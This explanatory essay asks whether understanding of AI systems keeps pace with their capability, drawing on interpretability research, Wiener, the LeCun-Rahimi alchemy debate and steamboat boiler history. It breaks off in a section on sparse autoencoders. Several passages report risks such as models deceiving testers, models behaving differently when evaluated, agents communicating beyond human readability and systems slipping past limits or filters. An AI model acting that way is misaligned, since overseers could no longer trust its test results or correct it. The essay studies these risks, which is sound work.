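# Whether scientific understanding of AI systems keeps pace with their development

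## What it means to understand an AI system

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can make a system more capable without being able to explain how it works. Capability, measured by the tasks a system can complete, has grown quickly. Within a few years, language models, the systems behind chatbots, went from finishing sentences to writing software and mathematical proofs. Researchers also know more about these systems than they did, but they disagree about how far that knowledge lags behind capability and whether the lag is dangerous. They disagree partly because the word "understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge. Telling them apart requires some idea of how developers make these systems.

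### How training produces a working system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical operations that turn one string of numbers into another. In a language model, the input numbers represent pieces of text, and the output numbers give a probability for each possible next piece. The computation in between depends on the network's parameters, which set the strength of the connections inside it. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, a large model has billions or even trillions of parameters, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones.

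Training improves on the random values. The network receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and a separate algorithm then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the loss smaller. It nudges each parameter in the helpful direction, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule in one line:

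$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the list of parameters at step $t$, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ lists the slope for each parameter, meaning how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the update. If a parameter is 2.0, its slope is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, its next value is 1.7. Developers usually add further rounds of training, on examples of good answers or on rewards for success, but these also make small updates to the parameters.

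Nobody writes the instructions a network follows to translate French or add two numbers. Developers choose the network's shape, the data, the loss and the update rule. Training then finds parameters that reduce the loss, and these determine the procedure the finished network follows. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write a function that tells dogs from cats given only the brightness of each pixel. People turned to training because nobody can write such a function by hand. The update rule needs only the slopes of the loss, so it works equally well whether or not anyone learns what the parameters do. Developers therefore normally get a working system without an explanation of how it works.

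People in the field often say that models are grown rather than built. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work is like gardening. You water and weed, he said, but "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" The comparison describes the result well but slightly understates how much control developers have over the process. A gardener doesn't design the seed, whereas developers choose everything that goes into a training run and can repeat the run with one thing changed.

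Ordinary software is different, even when it takes far too many steps for a person to check. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) use the example of the Four Color Theorem, which says that any flat map needs at most four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by having a computer check 1,834 graphs, which took over a month. No mathematician can check all that by hand. But because Appel and Haken had written the method, they could in principle have said at any moment which graph the computer was checking, and how.

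Suppose a mathematician trains a neural network on graphs that do and don't allow a four-colouring. It never makes a mistake on fresh test graphs, and after a minute or so it passes all 1,834. The mathematician has an answer but doesn't know what algorithm produced it. Duede and Davey conclude that the output gives no purely rational ground for belief of the kind Appel and Haken had. They trace this to the trained network, which nobody can read, even though the code that trains it is as readable as any other program and students write such code in a first course.

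### Three kinds of understanding

Behavioural prediction means knowing what a system will do in given conditions, from tests or past trends, without knowing why. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal steps by which a trained model produces an output. A theory of training gives general laws for how data, size and training method shape the resulting model. Simon and colleagues similarly divide the study of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) into the levels of psychology, biology and physics. Arithmetic is a good example for comparing how much each kind of understanding can tell us, because everyone knows the right answers.

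If a model gets 98% of ten thousand test additions right, a tester can expect it to get about 98% right on another batch drawn the same way. This kind of behavioural prediction is enough for many purposes. Computational reliabilism, a position in philosophy, defends this sort of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes it as the view that people may believe the results of a process that mostly yields trustworthy ones, even if they cannot access its inner workings. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) accepts this for machine learning in astronomy, provided that other methods independently check the results.

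Test scores are a weak guide to how a model will answer questions that don't resemble the test. In 2024, people discovered that the language models of the day said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions this error. A score on ten thousand addition problems would not have predicted or explained it.

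Mechanistic explanation aims to show why a system behaves as it does. Its best successes so far concern small networks trained on a single task, such as modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such network that learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. With $N$ numbers instead of twelve, the network places the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi k n/N$ and combines two angles using the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. It does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$, so that a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is far from it on another.

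Researchers can check such an account against the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way for one particular input. (Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every question.) If the circle account is right, the signal reaching a neuron when the network adds $n$ and $m$ should be a sum of two waves:

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}n + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}m + \beta_k\right)$$

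*Assign and Add* (2026) found that this formula almost perfectly matches the signals in a small trained model, so researchers can write down what the neurons are doing for that one operation.

Addition is harder to explain in general-purpose language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports the same wave-like patterns (Fourier features) in such models. Some components mainly estimate the size of the sum, while others mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to a set of 28 neurons in one layer. But when the researchers tried to steer the model toward a different sum by changing the features involved, they had to scale the change by a factor of ten, which suggests that these features don't fully control what later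 layers do. Researchers also disagree about what kind of procedure the models use. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for separate digit positions, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had argued that models rely on a "bag of heuristics". It also acknowledges that there is not yet a unified account of basic arithmetic in language models.

The 9.11 mistake has a partial explanation. Transluce, an independent research lab, looked at which activations in a Llama model were strongest during the question and found some that usually went with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. This explains one error, but not how many similar errors exist or why training tied decimals to dates so strongly.

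A theory of training would address that last matter. A complete one would let developers predict whether a given mix of data and methods will produce a network that adds by rotation, memorises sums, or makes errors with decimals. Only fragments of such a theory exist. In models trained on addition from scratch, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) determines whether the wave-like structure appears. Mathematicians have also started to study why the structure arises in simple algebraic tasks. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they expect that extending it to whole language models will take considerable time. The theory they have in mind would mostly describe coarse averages. It might predict a model's overall error rate on sums quite well, but not whether the model gets 36 + 59 right or which neurons are responsible.

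### Hidden, or too complex to follow

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which have too many steps, happening too fast, for anyone to follow. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the definition to AI and interprets "could never" as a practical limit, set by people's limited time, money and computing power.

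Under this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person, so opacity can have different causes. A company may keep its model secret, which publication would fix. A user may lack technical training, in which case a course would help. Neither remedy addresses opacity caused by a model's complexity, which prevents even experts with full access from understanding it.

Simon and colleagues point out that experimenters can record every parameter, activation and gradient in a neural network, and they conclude that the central obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. This is compatible with Humphreys's view, because they use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, while he calls a process opaque whenever people fail to grasp the parts that matter, hidden or not. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water.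 The output would be a mountain of tape with nothing on it labelled "temperature" or "turbulence". Someone who has all the parameters of a language model is in much the same position.

There may be a further obstacle that studying a network's computations for longer would not remove. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses later work in which Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado suggest that some internal representations have features that match no familiar concept, and ask whether some of these might be permanently unknowable. Nobody has shown this for language models. The circle in modular addition is encouraging, because humans recognised the trigonometry even though no one had taught it to the network.

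Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition doesn't specify which elements of a process are relevant. If the elements are large stages of a computation, people may know them all, and the process isn't opaque. If they are single additions, people can't know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The definition is also all or nothing, so a network with one relevant element still unknown counts as opaque, just like a network about which nobody knows anything. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues for degrees. A notion with degrees is more useful for discussing progress in AI, because it allows a model to become less opaque over time, or the next model to be more opaque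 than the last.

### A gap in level and a gap in rate

People often confuse the claim that AI systems are poorly understood with the claim that understanding of them grows more slowly than their capability. The first is about the level of understanding at one time and the second is about how two rates of growth compare, so either could be true without the other.

Any claim about how well people understand AI systems needs a standard to measure against. *If Anyone Builds It* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant. Few specialists would dispute that understanding of today's models is very low by that standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal mechanisms, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues,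 2025). In its summary post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company acknowledged that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." Deep Blue is a demanding standard, though. One could ask instead whether people understand a model well enough for a particular decision, such as whether to let it run a company's payroll, and the answer will vary with the decision. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that research into the insides of models is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the big problems in AI require, a range that spans a factor of a hundred and rests on no calculation.

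Understanding can be at a low level and still improve quickly. Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine that his field is "well ahead of where we were five years ago", which contradicts neither the previous paragraph nor the rate claim. Suppose researchers can explain 10 of the 100 things this year's model does, and 20 of the 400 things next year's model does. The number of things they can explain has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

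To show that understanding is falling behind development, researchers would have to track both over the same years and find a fair way to compare them, since they have no common unit. Supporting evidence could include a falling share of explained behaviour, or a growing delay between when models gain an ability and when someone first explains well how they do it. Without such measurements, people rely on judgement. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that each generation of models is so much more complex than the last that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models) is unlikely to catch up at its current pace. Simon and colleagues are much more hopeful, but concede that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago.

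Whether understanding keeps pace with development depends heavily on whether knowledge of one model carries over to the next. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different designs and data represent things in similar ways, and more so as they get larger. If that holds up, researchers who work out a mechanism once may not have to start again with every release, and understanding could gain ground even on fast-growing systems. But the evidence is mixed. The apparent similarity depends on how it is measured, and *Convergent Evolution* finds that models with similar-looking representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in how those representations function. This matters for deciding how to respond to a low level of understanding, because waiting will help if the gap is closing but make things worse if it is widening, unless developers slow down or researchers find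 a way to speed up.

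## Why a lag in understanding could be dangerous

A lag in understanding is dangerous only under certain conditions. People baked with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and their ignorance did them little harm. The argument that a lag is dangerous in the case of AI rests on four premises, which are worth separating because critics accept some and reject others.

1. Developers can raise a system's capability without being able to explain how it works.
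2. Tests cannot cover every condition in which people will use the system.
3. As systems gain power, their errors cost more, and some may be impossible to undo.
4. Explanation takes time, perhaps longer than it takes to build the next, more powerful system.

If all four are true, a developer could release a system with a serious fault that no test had revealed, and the fault could cause permanent damage before anyone understood it. Some people conclude that nobody should build such systems without a plan for making them safe, while others mainly want to speed up the research.

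The argument depends most on the premise about how much harm errors could do. The other three premises hold to some degree for many useful technologies, and people have usually coped by letting things fail, finding out why and fixing them. That works as long as each failure leaves someone able to learn from it. The premise about harm is also the hardest to test, because the most direct evidence for it would be a disaster.

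Few people dispute that a neural network can become more capable without anyone being able to explain how it works, because training requires only the gradient of the loss. Not all AI is built this way. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled that in his student days researchers "kind of understood everything" they were doing. They worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities in which every node and arrow has a clear meaning. The power of deep neural networks surprised him and many of his colleagues.

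A little arithmetic shows why tests leave room for failures. Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If people use it ten million times a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. More tests without a failure would lower this limit, but the estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption can fail because users think up new uses and attackers look for inputs that the testers missed.

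How much harm an AI system's errors do depends partly on what people let it do. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If a payroll system makes the same mistake, a company may underpay a thousand people, but it can pay them back. If a weapon fires by mistake, it can kill people, and nobody can undo that. A popular model also runs in many places at once, so a flaw in it is present in all of them.

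Explaining how a model behaves takes time, but how much that matters depends on how complete the explanation has to be. An engineer who wants to know why a model leaks passwords needs a much less complete explanation than a scientist who wants to account for everything the model does.

### Machines that outrun their critics

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought these programs disproved the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine except what someone had put in, and that people could therefore always step in and correct it.

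Norbert Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he argued that this could happen too late to prevent damage. A machine works faster than people do, so it may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so and can criticize it. He therefore wrote that understanding of machines should develop *pari passu* (at an equal pace) with their performance. He compared the problem to driving a car so fast that it hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

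An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his legs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could stop it at any time, but unsold bottles might bankrupt him before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

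Wiener's most worrying example was a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games instead, and if the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that destroyed the country. They also couldn't test it in the conditions that matter most, because an error there would be too dangerous.

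Wiener was mainly concerned with machines that act faster than people can follow. Slowing the machine down, or making it wait for approval, would help with that. It would help less when developers finish new systems faster than researchers can explain the old ones, which is the version of the problem that now gets more attention. Wiener touched on this too when he warned against the "naive assumption" that putting new scientific powers to use faster always makes people better off.

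### Two recent versions of the argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. He argues that if developers don't know what goes on inside a model, they can't predict its harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out.

Amodei thinks deception is a special case. A tester who wants to know whether a model is bad at sums can give it more sums. But if the worry is that a model might deceive people, the tester can't rely on its outward behaviour. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might tell you something but is obviously unreliable. This strengthens the premise about tests considerably, because more of the same tests wouldn't help. But it applies only to models that do deceive, and Amodei noted in 2025 that opacity also made it hard to get firm evidence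 about whether models would do so outside artificial experiments. People were left with theoretical arguments, which some found thoroughly convincing and others laughable. He had some sympathy with both reactions.

Amodei makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a weapon. Developers can only discover a jailbreak by trying it, and the number of possible tricks is huge. He hopes that people who could see inside a model might be able to block all of them systematically. Nobody has shown this yet, and understanding how a model works may not be enough to block every jailbreak. He also points to a more ordinary problem, which is that lenders can't use opaque models for some mortgage decisions because the law requires lenders to give reasons.

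He concluded that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence, and he worried that very powerful systems would arrive before the tools to inspect them were ready. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

Horvitz, who works outside the companies that specialise in frontier models, reached a similar view. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than understanding of the principles behind them. In June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* that gave three reasons why the lag might grow. TechRadar describes the three reasons in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

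AI systems now help design, refine and evaluate other AI systems. One danger is that performance may keep improving while people understand less and less of how the improvements came about. Horvitz and West suggest that systems contributing to their own development should also produce explanations people can check.

A lag could also be dangerous because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) increasingly deal with each other. Their messages could drift away from ordinary language and still work for the agents, while someone watching the whole group could no longer follow how it reached a decision. One proposal is for researchers to study such groups and encourage forms of communication that humans can read.

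An AI agent that works with someone for months can build a detailed picture of that person's preferences and fears, while the person learns little about the agent. Horvitz and West add that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" as they get used to relying on it.

These mechanisms are possible, but the article doesn't measure their strength. If they are real, they make the premise about time more serious, because they would slow explanation while speeding up development. But Horvitz and West ask for less than Amodei's full "brain scan" of a model. They want enough insight to keep oversight meaningful, and argue that even partial understanding helps catch risks early.

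### The charge of alchemy

The standard objection to this is that technologies often work long before anyone can explain them. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made it forcefully in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had just won a "test of time" award for an old paper at NIPS, a major machine learning conference (Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, 2018). Rahimi, who worked at Google, said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He offered this as an alternative to the popular slogan that machine learning is the new electricity, according to notes a viewer posted in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017).

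Alchemists had recipes that worked and bad explanations for them. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) gave modern examples. Adding up numbers in a different order could lead training to a dramatically different solution. A better algorithm for reducing training error could make a network do worse on new data, because practitioners had chosen their designs to suit the old algorithm. Batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network, worked "amazingly well", but nobody understood it. Rahimi and Recht also corrected one of their examples. A software bug had rounded 0.999 up to 1 and led to division by zero, which had looked like instability in an algorithm.

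In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory. People had telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Complaining that practice had outrun theory was, he wrote, like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later studied the theory of it. He thinks theory comes later because theorists like simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it has some practical importance. He also thinks insisting on theory does harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work.

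LeCun is surely right that invention shouldn't wait for theory. If researchers had waited for a proof, they might still be waiting, and theorists would have nothing to explain. But Rahimi and Recht hadn't asked anyone to wait. In their addendum, they expressly reject slowing innovation and ask for better experiments more than for new theorems. In 2018, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones mattered.

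Rahimi's best reply was that alchemy might do for a photo-sharing service, but AI had become too important to society for such slapdash methods. LeCun's list doesn't counter this, because it shows that people invented things before they understood them, but not that those things were safe to use in the meantime.

Windows on Theory compares cryptography before modern theory to alchemy. The German military trusted its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while Allied codebreakers were reading the messages. AI systems also have attackers, and when someone is looking for weaknesses in a system, years of apparently good service prove very little about its security.

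### What made steam boilers safer

Steam is the best item on LeCun's list for testing the argument, because historians have counted the failures. By 1826, when Alabama passed the first state law requiring inspections, 41% of all American steamboats ever built had sunk or met some other violent end, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. State laws achieved little because they applied only to travel within each state. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

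Most explosions happened at or near docks. When a boat stopped, the crew kept the fire going so that they wouldn't have to build up steam again. But the main shaft of the engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so when the engine stopped, the pump did too. The water level fell, the fire heated bare metal, and the metal weakened. The textbook formula for the stress in the wall of a cylinder shows why this was so dangerous:

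$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the radius and $t$ the thickness of the wall. A typical boiler was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. If the pressure was 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was $100 \times 21 / 0.25$, or 8,400 pounds per square inch. Cold wrought iron can withstand several times that stress, but red-hot iron may not, so a boiler whose iron overheated could burst at a pressure it had held all day.

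Steamboat operators knew that boilers tended to explode when the water in them ran low, but they didn't know why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran careful experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

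The team showed that water did not turn into explosive gas inside a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that the more water they injected into very hot steam, the more the pressure fell. Many people had believed that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

Few people on the rivers heard about any of this. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted the Institute's at length, which Langlois and colleagues regard as a possible turning point in popular understanding. Even then, some engineers weren't interested. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in December 1850. The captain wrote that a boy had offered a pamphlet about explosions that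 same day to the boat's engineer, who replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books. As late as 1872, a magazine published an article, listed in HeatingHelp's *Boiler Explosions*, to refute the idea that electricity caused the explosions.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The explosion killed 151 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 160 according to the New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo*. The law set up only weak inspections. A much stronger law in 1852 changed the rules for engineers, required new safety devices and created a proper inspection service.

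Langlois and colleagues give yearly explosion rates and estimates of the distance people travelled on the western rivers. Multiplying the two gives approximate numbers of explosions and deaths for the first five years of their data, and for the five years before and the five years after each law.

| Years | Person-miles travelled (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles |
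|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 38 |
| 1833–37 | 1,987 | 45 | 437 | 23 |
| 1839–43 | 3,882 | 39 | 316 | 10 |
| 1847–51 | 7,812 | 68 | 817 | 9 |
| 1853–57 | 12,480 | 29 | 232 | 2 |

Explosions per mile fell in every period, even before there was any federal law. Deaths per mile fell overall but rose slightly in 1833–37 and again in 1847–51, when the average explosion killed more people than in the period before. Total deaths mostly rose until the 1850s, largely because people were travelling much more. Someone who looked only at the explosion rate would have seen steady progress and missed the rise in deaths. Based on a statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues credit the 1852 law with a dramatic initial effect but find no such effect for the 1838 law, even though the explosion rate more than halved between the periods on either side of it.

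Much of the improvement came from many small changes by craftsmen. Around 1850 they replaced brittle cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of boilers, and better glass let them fit gauges that showed the water level. The most important change was the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was at the dock. Langlois and colleagues also think that concentrated ownership may have given owners more reason to train and supervise their crews. They suggest that government research, and the effort to spread its results, may have improved safety more than government rules did.

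But scientific research didn't always lead to useful devices. Bernhardt describes the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy with a low melting point to warn of overheating. It grew out of the government's research, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats. It apparently didn't work well, practical engineers hated it, and by the early 1860s they had got rid of it.

Thermodynamics, the theory that LeCun had in mind, played little part in any of this. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, but physicists only worked out the general laws around 1850. Carnot's work leads to a limit on how much of the heat an engine can turn into useful work:

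$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, an engine can convert at most one third of its heat input to work. This limit is a deep result, and it matters for building more efficient engines, but it can't be used to predict whether a riveted iron plate will hold. Boilers became safer through more modest knowledge of how they failed and what to do about it.

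The history of steam partly supports LeCun, since boilers became much safer without a full theory. It also supports Rahimi and Recht, because years of practice had left people with false beliefs about explosions, and simple controlled experiments corrected them. This history suggests that research on how AI systems fail may improve safety more, at least at first, than a general theory of how they work.

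### Flight, medicine and the limits of comparison

Flight fits the same pattern. The Wright brothers had no complete theory of lift, but in 1901, two years before their first powered flight, they measured the performance of small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel. Later engineers learned from accidents. When two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months in 1954, the authorities grounded the rest. Investigators put a Comet's body in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had worn out the metal.

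Medicine better supports the view that good tests are enough. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. Clinical trials can show that a drug is safe and effective without showing why, but only for the kinds of patients in the trial. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children because nobody had properly tested it for use in pregnancy. Governments responded by demanding better tests, which improved safety well before scientists identified the main molecular target behind the defects in 2010.

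Unlike a boiler under inspection or a drug in a trial, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Horvitz and West warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and may respond with what the evaluators expect. If so, a clean test record may be weaker evidence of reliability than the formula for failure rates implies.

AI also changes faster. The western steamboat engine had settled into a standard design by the end of the 1830s, so a lesson from one explosion applied to hundreds of other boats. Human bodies change even less. AI developers may replace a model within months, and it isn't clear how many of the lessons carry over to the next one. Unlike boilers, AI models can also help design their successors.

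The most important difference is that people could recover from the earlier failures. Other boats survived even terrible explosions, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong after the Comet accidents. The argument about AI depends on the possibility of a failure so large that nobody could recover from it. The history of steam can't show that such a failure is likely, but it can't offer much reassurance either, because boilers never posed that kind of risk.

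AI researchers have one advantage over Bache, who had to blow up a boiler to study an explosion. They can rerun a failed model as often as they like, recording every number inside it and changing one thing at a time.

### Is explanation necessary at all?

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, thinks the argument puts too much weight on explanation. In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, he warned against what researchers call the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works inside. Most technologies don't have to meet that standard; they only have to work reliably under real conditions. Kapoor thinks interpretability is valuable, but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. For example, a filter that checks a model's answers can block dangerous ones without anyone looking inside the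 model.

Crooked Timber (2026) points out that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random numbers, even when they couldn't follow the calculations in detail. Regulators and courts can also learn a lot about an AI system without deciphering its neural network. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes how UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about an AI system called nH Predict. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and details of its internal review board. Companies sometimes say a system is too complex to explain when they would prefer not to discuss it.

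Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability from its power. A model may be able to solve very hard problems, but it can only affect the world through the connections people give it. This challenges the premise that errors will do more harm as systems improve. If people limit what a system can reach, they can limit the damage it does, even if they can't explain how it works.

This seems right, but it relies on people keeping those limits in place. A more capable system is more useful when it can send emails, move money and run other programs, so companies have good reasons to let it. It may also be better at finding ways around the limits. Similarly, a filter can only stop a harmful answer that it detects, and a system that deceives people might produce answers that look harmless.

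Kapoor also doesn't think that reliability is good enough yet. In February 2026, he and Narayanan announced a paper in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that tries to quantify the "capability-reliability gap" in AI agents. In his view, developers should have to show that they know how often a system fails, rather than how it works.

For many uses, it is probably better to judge an AI system by how reliably it works than by how well people understand it. A company that uses AI to check invoices can measure the error rate, refund any money lost to mistakes, and stop using the system if there are too many. This standard is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, because nobody can show that it works reliably under real conditions without first taking that risk.

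## What researchers can see inside trained models

Researchers could find a serious fault before it does harm by looking for it inside the model. The main difficulty is working out which of the numbers a model computes, or which combinations of them, mean something. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They examine whether understanding models makes them safer. They think it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary tests miss.

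### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is the smallest working unit of a network. In older text networks, researchers found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But a typical neuron in a large language model responds to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Researchers call such a pattern a feature if it corresponds to a recognisable concept.

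Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to represent: Texas, rabbits and chocolate. It can use three directions on a flat plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{Texas} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{rabbits} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{chocolate} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activation by that concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If the text is only about Texas, the readings are 1 for Texas and −0.5 each for rabbits and chocolate. Networks commonly turn negative values into zero, which leaves only Texas. If the text is about rabbits in Texas, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for rabbits and −1 for chocolate, so the network still identifies the right concepts, but at half strength.

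This works because most passages of text involve only a few of the concepts a model knows. With thousands of neurons, a model can have far more directions than neurons and still keep them nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little with one another. Someone who studied only the first neuron in the example would see it react to all three concepts and might conclude that it made no sense. In work published in September 2022 in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers built tiny models to study how such mixed neurons arise.

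### Splitting an activation into features

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what the concepts are. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that does this. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each activation of the original model as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i + e$$

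Here $h$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active that feature is, and $e$ is the error, the part of the activation that the sum does not capture. The activation for the word "Dallas" might be 2.1 times a Texas feature, plus 0.9 times a feature for cities, plus some error, with millions of other features at zero.

Training adjusts the dictionary to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

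$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|$$

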